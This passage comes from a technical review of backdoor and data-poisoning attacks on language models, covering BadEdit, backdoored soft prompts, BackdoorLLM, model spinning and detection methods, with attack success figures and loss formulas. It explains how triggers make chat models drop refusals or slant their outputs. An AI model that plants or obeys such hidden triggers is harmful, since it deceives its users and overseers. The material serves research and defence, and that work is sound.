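| Opinions in conversation | 5.39% | 96.40% | 96.92% | 82.50% | 84.39% |

The edit took two minutes on GPT2-XL and changed about 2% of its weights. It barely affected performance on clean inputs. With few-shot prompts, accuracy on SST-2 fell from 86.12% to 86.08%, and the CoQA score fell from 44.5% to 44.3%. Zero-shot accuracy stayed at 57.8%, which is little better than guessing.

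Al Nahian and colleagues loosely describe BadEdit as an example of work on classification. In its facts task, the model completes statements about people's native languages, and the payload is always "Hungarian", a single fixed word much like a label. In its conversation task, the payload is a reply that starts by saying the model doesn't like the topic the user asked about. The model then continues in its own words, sometimes with racist abuse, so this is open text, although the opening follows a template and Li and colleagues cut replies off at 30 tokens. They acknowledge that their targets were relatively simple and that the method may struggle with triggers based on whole sentences or grammar.

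### Does editing work on larger models?

Li and colleagues also edited Falcon-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. The ASR was above 96% in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and task, and 91.6% in the other. Llama-2-13B needed more examples than GPT2-XL to reach a high ASR, and its ASR was clearly lower when the attacker had between 5 and 11 examples.

A later benchmark found much weaker results. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, ran BadEdit on GPT-2 and on two Llama models that their developer had trained for chat. The figures in brackets are for the same edited model without the trigger:

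| Model | SST-2, zero-shot | SST-2, few-shot | Slanted answers, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion) | 99.5% (58.9%) | 98.6% (49.7%) | 90.3% (38.2%) |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 88.6% (51.0%) | 65.5% (56.9%) | 40.5% (45.5%) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 60.7% (48.1%) | 71.1% (48.0%) | 50.8% (44.3%) |

On Llama-2, the trigger added only 9 points in the few-shot test and nothing for slanted answers. It is unclear what the last column measures, because the appendix describes the facts task as BadEdit's only generative test. Li, Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models resist weight poisoning better. They suggest that these models have more redundant parameters, which makes it harder to find the keys and values to change, but they do not test this explanation.

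Size is only one possible reason for the difference. The Llama models were pretrained differently and received extra training for chat. The 8-billion-parameter model is only slightly larger than the 7-billion one, yet its zero-shot ASR on SST-2 was 28 points lower. Li, Huang and colleagues also say they kept the original settings, including which layers to edit, whereas Li, Li and colleagues chose the layers separately for each model. The original experiments reached 98.7% on SST-2 with a 13-billion-parameter model, so size alone doesn't prevent the attack, though it may raise the number of examples the attacker needs. These results don't show how size affects backdoors planted by fine-tuning, which changes the weights in a different way.

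### Backdoors in trained prompts and instructions

An attacker can also plant the backdoor in a soft prompt, without changing the model's weights. A company might send a few labelled examples to a service provider, which trains a soft prompt for a well-known model and sends the prompt back. If a malicious provider has put a backdoor in the prompt, the company won't find it by checking the model's weights.

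In *PPT*, Du and colleagues (2022) trained soft prompts that create a shortcut from a trigger word to the attacker's label word. They report an attack success rate of 99% on text classification with almost no loss of accuracy. According to *TrojFSP* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023), this attack needs hundreds of training examples. This limits its practical use, since people often choose prompt tuning because they have only a few examples.

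*BadPrompt* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested a backdoor attack on RoBERTa-large, an encoder that classifies by filling in a blank, as in "The movie is ___", using 16 training examples per label. Across five sentence data sets and two prompt-training methods, the ASR was 89% to 99% and clean accuracy was 85% to 92%. On three of the data sets, two poisoned examples were enough for an ASR above 97%. The lowest ASRs were on a question-sorting task, whose 96 training examples imply six labels. Two older attacks also reached high ASRs but cut clean accuracy on the two-label tasks to about 50%, no better than guessing.

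These results are weaker evidence about prompts than they appear, for two reasons. The attack trains the model's weights along with the soft prompt, as Zheng and colleagues point out, so the model does not stay clean. Cai and colleagues also build the triggers from words that a clean model already associates with the target label. Such words would push an untampered classifier towards that label too, but the main results table has no ASR for an untampered model.

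Zheng and colleagues kept the model frozen and again used about 16 examples per label. With so few examples, poisoning upsets the balance between the labels. Suppose there are n labels with m clean examples each, and the attacker makes triggered copies of a fraction α of the examples from every other label. The target label then has

$$
m+\alpha m(n-1)
$$

examples, while each other label still has m. With two labels, 16 examples each and α at one half, that is 24 against 16. The prompt then learns to favour the target label even without a trigger, and clean accuracy on the other label falls. Using less poison doesn't solve the problem. With α at 0.1, the ASR on SST-2 was only 35%.

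A soft prompt can also overfit a tiny training set. With a prompt of 20 vectors, the loss on new sentences was 50% to 85% higher than on the training sentences. Zheng and colleagues reduce the weight of the clean target-label examples, train only one vector, and add a loss term that makes the model attend to the prompt mainly when the trigger is present. They report an ASR above 99% with little loss of clean accuracy. Their trigger is a sentence structure. Shen and colleagues found that this kind of trigger can change some labels without any backdoor, so the backdoor may account for less than the full 99%.

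Removing the soft prompt removes the backdoor from a frozen-model attack. The prompt won't normally work with a different model, because its vectors only have meaning for the model it was trained with. Soft prompts can also adapt planners, but PPT, BadPrompt and TrojFSP all aim to change a classifier's labels. *TrojLLM* (2023) describes a similar attack that uses prompts made of ordinary words, and reports that it worked through the public interfaces of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This attack falls outside the definition of a backdoor used here, because the attacker changes no part of the model.

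Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Instructions as Backdoors*, put the trigger in the instruction instead. In instruction tuning, each training example contains a task description, an input and the desired answer. Li, Li and colleagues describe attackers in this line of work as inserting triggers into the instructions or prompts and changing the matching answers. A user who sorts thousands of reviews will probably send the same instruction with each one, so a single triggered instruction could affect the whole batch. Li, Li and colleagues object that such attacks need all the training data and a lot of computing power. This isn't true of BadPrompt, which they include in the criticism. Its smallest training sets had 32 examples, and Cai and colleagues ran it on two consumer graphics cards.

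### Labels and open text in the same models

In *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues used data poisoning to plant several kinds of payload in the same four chat models, so labels and open text can be compared directly. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

They used five types of trigger, including a single odd word, a phrase that names a topic, a phrase that states the year, and a combination of all three. The payloads were a wrong sentiment label, a slanted answer, a refusal to help, and a harmful answer to a request that the model should refuse. The table gives the average ASR over the five triggers, with the ASR of the untampered model on triggered inputs in brackets:

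| Model | Wrong label | Slanted answer | Refusal | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 96.1% (53.7%) | 33.2% (1.5%) | 84.1% (0.2%) | 84.2% (26.3%) |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 97.5% (56.7%) | 57.2% (1.3%) | 90.1% (0.1%) | 89.8% (15.8%) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 98.7% (53.1%) | 48.8% (2.5%) | 82.1% (1.3%) | 84.2% (31.7%) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 98.2% (51.1%) | 53.3% (1.1%) | 85.3% (0.3%) | 88.9% (83.2%) |

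These averages are calculated from the paper's individual results. The printed average for refusals on Llama-2-7B is 92.09%, but the five individual results average 84.09%, which is also the figure in the paper's later table of defences. The printed averages for Llama-3 on the three open-text payloads are off by less than one point.

Labels have the highest ASR on every model, but the raw figures overstate their lead. The untampered models already scored 51% to 57%, as expected if about half of the test sentences had the attacker's label to begin with. In that case, the 96.1% ASR on Llama-2-7B means the trigger changed at least 92% of the remaining labels. That is still higher than any open-text average, but only slightly above the 90% for refusals on the 13-billion-parameter model.

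The averages for slanted answers are low, but the results differ widely between triggers. The single odd word reached 65% to 92%, and the combination of triggers reached 63% to 91%, while the phrase stating the year reached only 5% to 13%. Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that a number is not distinctive enough for a large model to link it to the payload. But the same phrase reached 91% to 100% for labels and 93% for refusals on Llama-2-13B, so the models could learn to respond to it.

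The length and variety of the payload don't explain the difference either. In the published examples, the "slanted" answers all open with the same three-word insult, which is as fixed as the refusal sentence and shorter. The difference may arise because chat models have learned to refuse politely and to avoid insulting people, so a backdoor that triggers an insult would have to overcome training that already supports refusals. Li, Huang and colleagues did not test this. Comparing an insult with an equally short, harmless phrase that the model rarely writes would help to settle it.

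Harmful answers are the most open-ended of the four payloads, because each has to fit the request. Even so, the ASR averaged above 80% for every model. With the single-word trigger, 100 triggered examples produced an ASR of 83%, compared with 88% for 400. On a Llama chat model with 70 billion parameters, three of the triggers reached between 81% and 86%. The backdoor probably only has to teach the model to stop refusing, not how to write such answers. The clearest example is Mistral, which complied with 83% of triggered requests before any tampering. Fine-tuning mostly made it refuse more often when the trigger was absent, which lowered its rate of harmful answers to untriggered requests from 84% to 58%.

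Defences also worked differently on the two payloads that Li, Huang and colleagues tested. On Llama-2-7B, fine-tuning on 100 clean examples reduced the average ASR for refusals from 84% to 38% but left the average for harmful answers at 84%. CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens as the model generates text, lowered the average ASR to 0.1% for refusals and 42% for harmful answers. The paper's table overstates how well the defences worked against harmful answers, because its "no defence" column repeats the five results for wrong labels, which average 96%. Li, Huang and colleagues argue that a fixed refusal gives a defence a stable pattern to remove, while harmful answers vary too much. They add that fine-tuning may weaken the model's safety training.

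*BackdoorLLM* also compares attacks on models that choose an answer with attacks on models that write one. The attacker controls the running model and adds a vector to its internal activations, rather than putting a trigger in the input. The attack succeeded 98% of the time when Llama-2-13B chose between a harmful and a harmless answer, but only 25% of the time when it wrote the answer, which is no better than without the attack. For toxic text on Vicuna-7B, another chat model, the attack succeeded 28% of the time when the model chose and 99% when it wrote. Models are therefore not always easier to attack when they choose from a short list than when they write.

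The benchmark also includes a payload that the model has to compute. The attacker puts worked examples with a false last step into the prompt, so that the model solves a maths problem and then multiplies the correct answer by a fixed number. The attack doesn't change the weights, so it too falls outside the definition of a backdoor, but it separates learning the pattern from being able to carry it out. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the false step appeared in more than 80% of every model's answers. Llama-2-7B reached the exact number the attacker wanted in 9% of its answers, Llama-2-70B in 39% and Llama-3-70B in 84%. Without the attack, these models solved 21%, 50% and 89% of the problems. The smaller models copied the false step but often made a mistake in the maths before they reached it.

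## How are backdoors planted in small generative models?

A backdoor can make a text generator produce an output nearly as simple as a label. In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) trained English-to-German translation models to produce the same four-token malicious output whenever the English sentence contained a trigger. They used Transformer-base, a standard translation model whose original version has about 65 million parameters, and trained on two datasets, IWSLT with 153,000 sentence pairs and WMT with 3.9 million.

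They also attacked a dialogue model of the same type, trained on 41 million exchanges from subtitles. The payload could be any abusive reply, and the poisoned data contained more than 134,000 different ones, each with at least one word from a hate-speech dictionary.

Sun and colleagues measured success with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short word sequences an output shares with a reference text. In the table, the "clean" columns compare ordinary outputs with a proper translation or reply, and the "payload" columns compare triggered outputs with the malicious text. The trigger was a rare word:

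| Poisoned pairs per 100 clean pairs | IWSLT, clean | IWSLT, payload | WMT, clean | WMT, payload | Dialogue, clean | Dialogue, payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.78 | 0 | 27.3 | 0 | 1.86 | 0 |
| 1 | 28.74 | 90.19 | 27.1 | 97.1 | 1.82 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 28.55 | 98.76 | 27.0 | 99.2 | 1.52 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 28.49 | 99.12 | 27.0 | 99.5 | 1.43 | 2.65 |
| 50 | 28.31 | 100 | 27.0 | 99.9 | 1.25 | 4.13 |

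In translation, one poisoned pair per 100 clean ones was enough to plant a backdoor, and the quality of ordinary translations barely fell. At that ratio, the payload score was higher on WMT than on IWSLT, possibly because WMT had about 39,000 poisoned pairs and IWSLT only 1,500. The type of trigger mattered little. On IWSLT at the lowest ratio, a trigger based on sentence structure scored 87.0 and a rare-word trigger scored 90.2.

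BLEU probably understates how often these attacks succeed. If 99 of 100 triggered sentences produce the four-token payload and the other produces an ordinary 20-token translation, the attack success rate (ASR) is 99%, but BLEU is only about 91 because the long translation contains many more word sequences than each payload does. The BLEU score of 90.19 on IWSLT could therefore correspond to an ASR of nearly 99%.

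BLEU is a poor measure of whether a backdoor works in dialogue, because most remarks have many good replies and the test set contains only one of them. Even a sensible reply rarely matches it. The untampered model scored only 1.86 on ordinary replies, so a payload score of 4.13 doesn't show that the backdoor failed. The backdoored model might have been abusive nearly every time or only occasionally. Counting the replies that contained a word from the dictionary would have settled this. *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit* (2020) had already used such a count for text completion, reporting the share of responses that contained toxic language at a poisoning rate of 2.5%.

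The clean scores are easier to interpret because both come from the same test. At the highest ratio, the dialogue model lost a third of its clean score, while the translation models lost less than 2%.

### Measuring success without a label

A generator can write half of the payload, reword it, or finish the user's sentence before starting the payload, and an exact-match test would count all of these as failures.

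In *Forcing Generative Models to Degenerate Ones*, Jiang, Kadhe and colleagues (2023) studied how to plant backdoors in two small models. They trained T5-small (about 60 million parameters) to summarise US Congressional bills and BBC news stories, and GPT-2 to continue Wikipedia articles and emails. The payload for every input was the same short passage about a medical condition, containing 12 technical terms.

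An obvious measure of an attack's success is ROUGE, which scores the overlap of words and phrases between an output and a reference text, here the payload. *Turning Generative Models Degenerate* (Jiang, Kadhe and colleagues, 2024) explains why this score can be too low or too high. If GPT-2 completes the user's paragraph and then writes the whole payload, the extra sentences lower the score even though the attack worked. If the payload is a normal summary with a false claim added at the front, the score is high even when the output omits the claim, because the rest of the text matches.

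They propose a measure called Target Match:

$$
\text{Target Match}(D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\;\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\mathbb{1}\{t \text{ appears in } M(x)\}
$$

D is a set of test inputs, M(x) is the model's output, and T is a list of phrases from the payload. The inner sum counts the phrases that appear in one output, and the outer sum averages over the inputs. In terms of the general ASR formula from Fendley and colleagues, the score F for one output is the share of phrases it contains. Target Match measures the attack's success on triggered inputs, and how often the payload appears without the trigger on clean ones. The phrases must be rare in the ordinary data, which is why Jiang and colleagues chose medical terms.

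A Target Match of 50% can mean that half of the outputs contain all 12 terms or that every output contains six. The difference matters to both an attacker and the user of a planner, since half of a harmful plan may do nothing. The measure also requires a predefined list of phrases, so it can't detect a payload that uses new words each time.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) still uses measures of this type. The payload is a mention of a chosen person, company or topic. One score is based on how often the mention appears when the trigger is present. The other tests whether, without the trigger, the mention appears no more often than it does with a clean model. The attacker poisons about 10% of the preference data, which are pairs of answers with one marked as better.

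### Does the task or the training method matter more?

Jiang and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with prefix-tuning. Prefix-tuning freezes the model's weights and trains vectors that come before the input. It resembles a soft prompt, except that the vectors are added at every layer. The attacker controls only some of the training data, and the victim trains the prefix.

Jiang and colleagues used full fine-tuning and put a trigger sentence at the start of the text. They found that a poisoning rate of 1% was enough to backdoor summarization, while text completion needed at least 5%, and they conclude that completion is harder to attack. But the data sets differ a lot in size, and the two tasks look much alike when compared by number of poisoned examples. One percent is about 190 bills or 570 news stories, and 5% is about 470 Wikipedia passages or 290 emails. Jiang and colleagues also tested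 no rate between 1% and 5%, and they used a different model for each task.

For summaries, the attack was more successful with full fine-tuning than with prefix-tuning, and it leaked less of the payload on clean inputs. But for completion, the attack was more successful with prefix-tuning at poisoning rates up to 5%. Ordinary performance fell only slightly in all of these experiments.

The effect of the training method was much larger for rare-word triggers. On Congressional bills with a 10% poisoning rate, the fully fine-tuned T5-small reproduced the payload perfectly on triggered inputs, with a score of 1.0 on ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap of single words. With prefix-tuning, the same trigger scored 0.12. The follow-up experiments used only prefix-tuning, at a 5% poisoning rate, and the rare word had almost no effect on two of the four data sets and much less effect than a sentence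 on the other two. A rare word did work with full fine-tuning in Jiang and colleagues' earlier test and in Sun's translation models, so Jiang and colleagues generalize too far when they conclude from the follow-up experiments that rare words don't work as triggers in generative tasks.

The frozen model can't be the whole explanation either, because PPT used a trigger word to plant a backdoor in a classifier's soft prompt and reached 99%. A small set of trained vectors may be able to connect one word to a label but not to a long passage.

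Jiang and colleagues tested poisoning ratios of 1% to 10% in these experiments, and 1% was not enough for text completion. A later survey, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), nevertheless reports that ratios of 1% to 10% were enough.

Some payloads are harder to plant when the requested text is longer. *PoisonForge* (2026) tests instruction-tuned models trained on poisoned examples to insert a chosen item into their answers to one type of task. The average attack success rate was 33.7% when the requested text was 100 words long, 26.0% at 500 words and 11.4% at 1,000. The proposed explanation is that the item makes up a smaller share of a longer text, which weakens the training signal, while the model also has to keep the text coherent.

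*PoisonForge* also includes a payload that the attacker defines as a category, where the model should mention any of 86 names. The models produced only four to nine different names, mainly the two or three that appeared in the poisoned examples, so they had learned particular names instead of the category. An attacker who wants a payload that varies with the input therefore needs either many varied examples, as in Sun's dialogue data, or a different training method.

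### Slanting a text without replacing it

In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) designed a backdoor, which they call "model spinning", whose payload has no fixed wording. A summarising model behaves normally unless an article mentions a chosen name, in which case it writes a positive summary that still covers the article's content. The "slanted" answers from the 7B and 13B chat models in *BackdoorLLM* were closer to fixed text, because they began with the same insult each time.

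The attacker doesn't need to control the input, because the name occurs naturally in the news. He might run the model himself to flood social media with slanted summaries, or pass the model or its outputs to others who train on them.

Ordinary data poisoning would require thousands of articles that mention the name, each paired with a good positive summary. These don't exist for a new politician or product. Writing them by hand is slow, and producing them automatically requires the model that the attacker is trying to build.

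Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use a second model to score the summaries during training. To the main task of summarising well, the attacker adds a meta-task, which is a test the output has to pass when the trigger is present, such as "a sentiment classifier labels this text positive". The attacker doesn't have to supply any positive summaries, because the classifier's loss measures how far each output is from passing.

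That loss is hard to use for training the summariser. Training works by calculating how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss. But the summariser outputs probabilities, and the sentiment classifier needs words as input, so a word has to be chosen at each position before the classifier can process the text. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves the most probable word the same, so the classifier's output doesn't change and the calculation doesn't show how to adjust the weights.

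The solution is to skip the choice and feed the classifier a blend of all possible words. The attacker averages the classifier's word vectors over the whole vocabulary, weighted by the probabilities from the summariser:

$$
\phi(\theta(x))=\phi\big(\sigma(\theta(x))\times W_{\text{emb}}\big)
$$

Here θ(x) gives the summariser's raw score for each word, σ turns these scores into probabilities, φ is the classifier, and W_emb is its table of word vectors. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the blended word vectors pseudo-words.

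For example, a vocabulary might have three words, "great", "plain" and "awful", with values of +1, 0 and −1. If their probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the blend is −0.1. Moving 0.01 of probability from "awful" to "great" raises the blend to −0.08 and shifts the classifier's score slightly. If the classifier received only the most probable word, its input would be "plain" in both cases.

The full loss has four parts:

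$$
\ell=\alpha\,L_{\text{main}}(x,y)+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{meta}}(x^{*},z)+\frac{1}{c}\Big[\alpha\,L_{\text{main}}(x^{*},\tilde y)+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{meta}}(x,\bar z)\Big]
$$

The input x is an article without the trigger, and y is its proper summary. The input x* is the same article with the trigger added, and ỹ is y with the name inserted where needed. The sentiment z is the one the attacker chose, and z̄ is its opposite. The number α balances the main task against the meta-task, and c reduces the weight of the bracketed terms.

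The two terms outside the brackets train the model to summarise clean articles properly and to produce positive text for triggered ones. The L_main term in brackets trains it to summarise triggered articles properly too. The last term keeps the positive slant out of summaries of clean articles. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed the bracketed terms, over 99% of triggered outputs were classified as positive, but the ROUGE-1 score of those outputs fell from about 40 to below 2. The model had learned to produce text that the classifier labelled positive but that had nothing to do with the article.

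### How strong was the slant?

Most of the experiments used BART-base, an encoder-decoder with 140 million parameters, as the summariser. For open text they used GPT-2 with 124 million. The untampered model received the triggered inputs too, so the table includes the comparison that many backdoor experiments lack:

| Task | Text quality, untampered | Text quality, backdoored with trigger | Positive outputs, untampered | Positive, backdoored with trigger | Positive, backdoored without trigger |
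|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news summaries | 41.7 | 40.2 | 41.2% | 65.3% | 40.3% |
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 42.2 | 40.8 | 42.7% | 54.3% | 40.2% |
| Conversation summaries | 48.0 | 46.5 | 52.3% | 75.8% | 50.7% |
| Patent summaries | 40.1 | 39.9 | 83.6% | 91.7% | 44.3% |
| Summaries from 38 news publishers | 38.6 | 35.0 | 48.9% | 51.3% | 48.4% |
| Continuing a news text (GPT-2) | 26.3 | 29.4 | 48.3% | 94.4% | 34.8% |

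The quality measure is ROUGE-1 for the summaries (higher is better) and perplexity for GPT-2 (lower is better). Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts real text.

On BBC news, the backdoor raised the share of positive summaries by 24 percentage points. About 59% of the untampered model's summaries were not positive, so the backdoor made a net 41% of those positive. This is far below the near-perfect scores for fixed payloads in translation. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say the backdoor sometimes fails because its effect depends on where the name appears in the article, and because some articles are so negative that no coherent summary can be positive.

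Other meta-tasks worked about as well on BBC news. The share of toxic summaries rose by 18 percentage points, and the share that a classifier labelled as implying "disaster" rose by 38 points to 47.6%. In German-to-English translation, the share of outputs with the attacker's sentiment rose from 31.2% to 53.6%, but the BLEU score fell from 39.4 to 32.1. Translation allows less freedom than summarisation, and changing one word in a short text can alter its meaning.

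Of 15 trigger names tested on BBC news, eight raised positivity by 22 to 30 points and seven by only 8 to 11. Both groups included rare names, and all three invented names were in the stronger group, so the attack doesn't depend on existing text about the target. BART-large, with 406 million parameters, wrote better summaries than the smaller BART-base but had a slightly weaker slant, at 61.0% positive compared with 65.8%. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov still expect newer and larger models to give better results, but their comparison of two sizes doesn't support this for the slant.

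The summaries may be less accurate and less positive than the scores suggest. ROUGE measures shared words, not accuracy. In one published example, a backdoored model described an escaped lion as "lazy" and scored 56.2, while the untampered model's summary scored 47.6. The classifier that scored the outputs for sentiment had also supplied the training loss, so the model could have learned to exploit that classifier's weaknesses. It probably did, because the published GPT-2 samples repeat the word "fantastic" very often. A different classifier or human readers would have given a fairer test.

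The backdoor also changed the models' behaviour when the trigger was absent, and this was hard to detect from the quality scores. The share of patent summaries that were positive fell from 84% to 44% without the trigger, while their ROUGE-1 score fell by less than one point. The cause is probably the last term of the loss, which pushes outputs towards the opposite sentiment when there is no trigger.

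A slant without a trigger is easier to define but can require altering much of the training data. *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions* (2024) describes an experiment that replaced training summaries with ones of contrasting sentiment. Altering 5% of them had a slight effect, and altering 30% strongly skewed all three models. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used a rate of 28% in their own version of data poisoning. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but both used far more than the 1% that was enough for a fixed payload in T5-small.

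### Does the slant pass to downstream models?

In that version, the attacker uses a backdoored summariser to write positive summaries of articles that contain the trigger. After discarding weak ones, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had 79,960 of these and added them to 204,045 clean examples. They then trained a clean BART on the mixture. They also tested whether the slant survives when a victim fine-tunes a backdoored model on clean BBC news:

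| What the victim receives | Positive summaries with trigger | Gain over the untampered model | ROUGE-1 with trigger (untampered: 41.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | 53.7% | 12.5 points | 40.6 |
| A backdoored general model, before any training on summaries | 47.6% | 6.4 points | 38.1 |
| A backdoored summariser | 44.8% | 3.6 points | 41.4 |

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe all of these as transfer, but only the top row involves a form of distillation, where a second model learns from a backdoored one. Even in that case, the training data contained the trigger together with slanted summaries, so ordinary data poisoning explains the result.

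The other two rows show how well the backdoors persist. The backdoored summariser originally gained about 24 points, so clean fine-tuning removed roughly 85% of the slant. That loss is much greater than for BERT on film reviews, where Qi and colleagues found that a rare-word backdoor dropped by only a tenth of a point after clean training. Training length and settings differed, so the payload may not be the only cause. But a slant seems more fragile in principle, because it consists of small shifts in the probabilities of many words, and training on ordinary summaries pushes those probabilities back.

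The middle row is more relevant to planners because the model's task changed. The attacker used a different set of news articles to backdoor BART while it was still learning to fill in missing words, and the victim then trained it to summarise. Some of the slant survived, but the gain was small and the quality of triggered summaries fell by 3.6 points.

### Finding the trigger from the outputs

Many defences for classifiers flag an input if a small edit changes its label. Sun and colleagues show that this is unreliable for generators, because a clean model can give different valid answers to similar inputs. Their clean dialogue model answered "David" to one wording of a question about its name and "John" to another, which a defence that compares meanings would treat as a sign of a backdoor. In their tests on rare-word triggers, a defence that deletes words and compares the outputs wrongly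 flagged 2% of clean inputs on IWSLT, 4% on WMT and 21% in dialogue.

Their alternative uses a second model to estimate how probable the input is, given the output. A question about a name is plausible given either "David" or "John" as the reply, but improbable given a malicious reply that ignores the question. On the dialogue model, this method found 97% of rare-word triggers and wrongly flagged 2% of clean inputs. It should work less well on a spun summary, which still fits its article, but Sun and colleagues did not test this.

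Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose a detector for slants that needs only the model's inputs and outputs. The defender lists names that someone might want to promote or attack and inserts each one into a large set of test articles. The defender then runs the model on each article with and without the name and converts the outputs into vectors that represent their meaning. The average distance between the two versions measures how strongly the name affects the model. Averaging over many articles cancels out much of the harmless variation that caused problems in dialogue.

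Any inserted name will change a summary somewhat, so the defender compares the names with each other:

$$
\frac{d-M}{1.4826\times \text{MAD}}>2.24
$$

Here d is the average distance for one name, M is the median over all names, and MAD is the median of the absolute differences from M. If the median distance is 0.20 and the MAD is 0.02, a name with a distance of 0.35 scores about 5 and counts as a suspected trigger.

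Given a list of 40 company names, the detector found the trigger in three models with different meta-tasks. In a spun model, it also gave a high score to a company similar to the trigger company, which suggests that the slant had spread to related names. If the distances for clean names follow a normal curve, about one in 80 will pass the threshold by chance, so a defender with a list of thousands of names would have many false alarms to investigate.

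The main limitation is that the detector can only find triggers on its list of names, and each extra name requires another run over the whole set of articles. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov justify the list by pointing out that a slant is only useful to an attacker if it affects texts the attacker didn't write, so the trigger should be a natural name.

### Can a label or a plan be slanted?

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that spinning is impossible in classification. An article has many acceptable summaries, and some of them may be positive. A text with a single correct label leaves no such choice. One can write the argument with two sets. Let A(x) be the acceptable outputs for an input x, and let S be the outputs that pass the attacker's meta-task. The model can satisfy both the user and the attacker only if some output belongs to both sets:

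$$
A(x)\cap S\neq\varnothing
$$

For a classifier, A(x) contains one label. If that label is also in S, the attacker has nothing to change; otherwise, every successful attack produces an error that anyone who knows the correct label can spot. A longer output doesn't by itself solve this problem for the attacker. Part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word of a sentence as a noun, verb and so on, produces a long sequence, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also consider it impossible to spin because only one sequence is correct.

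The argument holds as long as each input has one correct label. Some film reviews are so mixed that careful readers disagree about them. A backdoor that pushed only those reviews towards "positive" would slant the classifier, but nobody could prove any single label wrong. A slant is therefore hard to hide when there is a single correct answer, which classification tasks usually have. Even so, a choice between two labels gives an attacker very little room to slant the output.

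The results for generators roughly fit the argument. GPT-2 could continue a news text in any way, and the backdoor made a net 89% of the outputs that would not otherwise have been positive into positive ones. The figure was 41% for summaries of BBC news and 33% for German translations, which also lost a lot of quality. The models and training settings also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

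A task plan usually has many acceptable versions. If a household robot has to fetch a cup, fill the water tank and get the milk before making coffee, it can do these in six different orders, and with four clean cups to choose from there are 24 plans. Most of these choices, such as whether to get the milk first, are useless to an attacker, who needs an acceptable plan that also serves the attack. For example, a robot asked to buy more coffee can order any of several brands. A backdoored planner could still order coffee but choose the attacker's brand whenever a certain name appears in the request.

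A plan to injure someone is different, because no user would accept it as a way of making coffee. Such a payload contradicts the main task, just as a false label does, and the planner has to abandon the request to deliver it. For payloads between these cases, whether they contradict the main task depends on how one defines an acceptable plan. For example, a planner might make the coffee and also unlock the front door. This plan passes if the only test is whether there is coffee in the cup at the end, but fails if the test includes the state of the house. A narrow definition of success therefore lets an attacker choose from more payloads that don't contradict the main task.

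Slanted plans are possible, but the training method may not carry over to them. A sentiment classifier can still treat a blend of "good" and "great" as a positive word, but a robot can't carry out a blend of "open" and "close", and the effect of one step depends on the steps before it. The attacker would need a model that can judge such blends usefully. Some slants don't need this method. To favour a brand, for example, the attacker can make as many poisoned examples as he wants by replacing one brand name with another in ordinary plans.

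The quality measures would not work for plans either. A summary with a slightly lower ROUGE score is usually still readable, but one misplaced step can ruin a plan. ROUGE-1 ignores order, so a plan that switches on the coffee machine before putting the cup under it gets the same score as the correct plan. A tester has to run or simulate the plans instead. If the slanted plan works, checking plans one at a time will reveal no error, so the tester has to run many requests with and without the suspected name and count how often the robot's choice changes.

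## What does a backdoor change inside a model, and can it be found?

Ordinary tests rarely contain the trigger, so researchers have looked for signs of tampering inside backdoored models, including in the attention heads of classifiers such as BERT. Each layer has several heads. For every word in a text, a head divides a total weight of 1 among all the words, and these weights set how much information passes to that word from each of them.

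Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, found that a trigger draws these weights away from the rest of the text. Some heads normally point to a word that carries sentiment, such as "brilliant", some to the marker that separates sentences, and some to a neutral word such as "acting". In backdoored classifiers, Lyu found heads of all three kinds that point to the trigger instead when it is present. Their attention also becomes more concentrated, which one can measure by its entropy:

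$$
H=-\sum_j a_j \ln a_j
$$

Here a_j is the weight on word j. In a ten-word review, equal weights of 0.1 give an entropy of 2.30. If the trigger gets 0.91 and the other nine words get 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.50. Lyu found that entropy fell on every data set and for every kind of head. But the average covers only heads whose attention had shifted to the trigger, so some fall was to be expected.

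Removing those heads made the classifiers more accurate on triggered inputs, which is better evidence that attention matters. Lyu also added a term to the attacker's training loss that rewards attention to the trigger, and this raised the attack success rate at almost every poisoning rate. Attention therefore seems to be part of how these backdoors work.

### Locating a backdoor in a text generator

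Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, looked for the parts of a generator that produce the payload. They began with three-layer toy models with 338,000 parameters, trained on strings of positive and negative words without grammar. The backdoor made a model switch from positive to negative words after one particular positive word.

Researchers took a backdoored toy model and replaced the output of one part at a time with that part's average output on inputs without the trigger. In the intact model, 35% of the ten most probable next words after the trigger were negative. Replacing the output of the feed-forward part of any layer, which is the part that BadEdit changes, reduced this to zero. Replacing the output of attention had mixed effects, and doing so in the first layer made the model's text incoherent.

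As a check, Lamparth and Reuel swapped a whole feed-forward part for a much simpler function:

$$
f(h)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i\,(a_i\cdot h)\,a_i
$$

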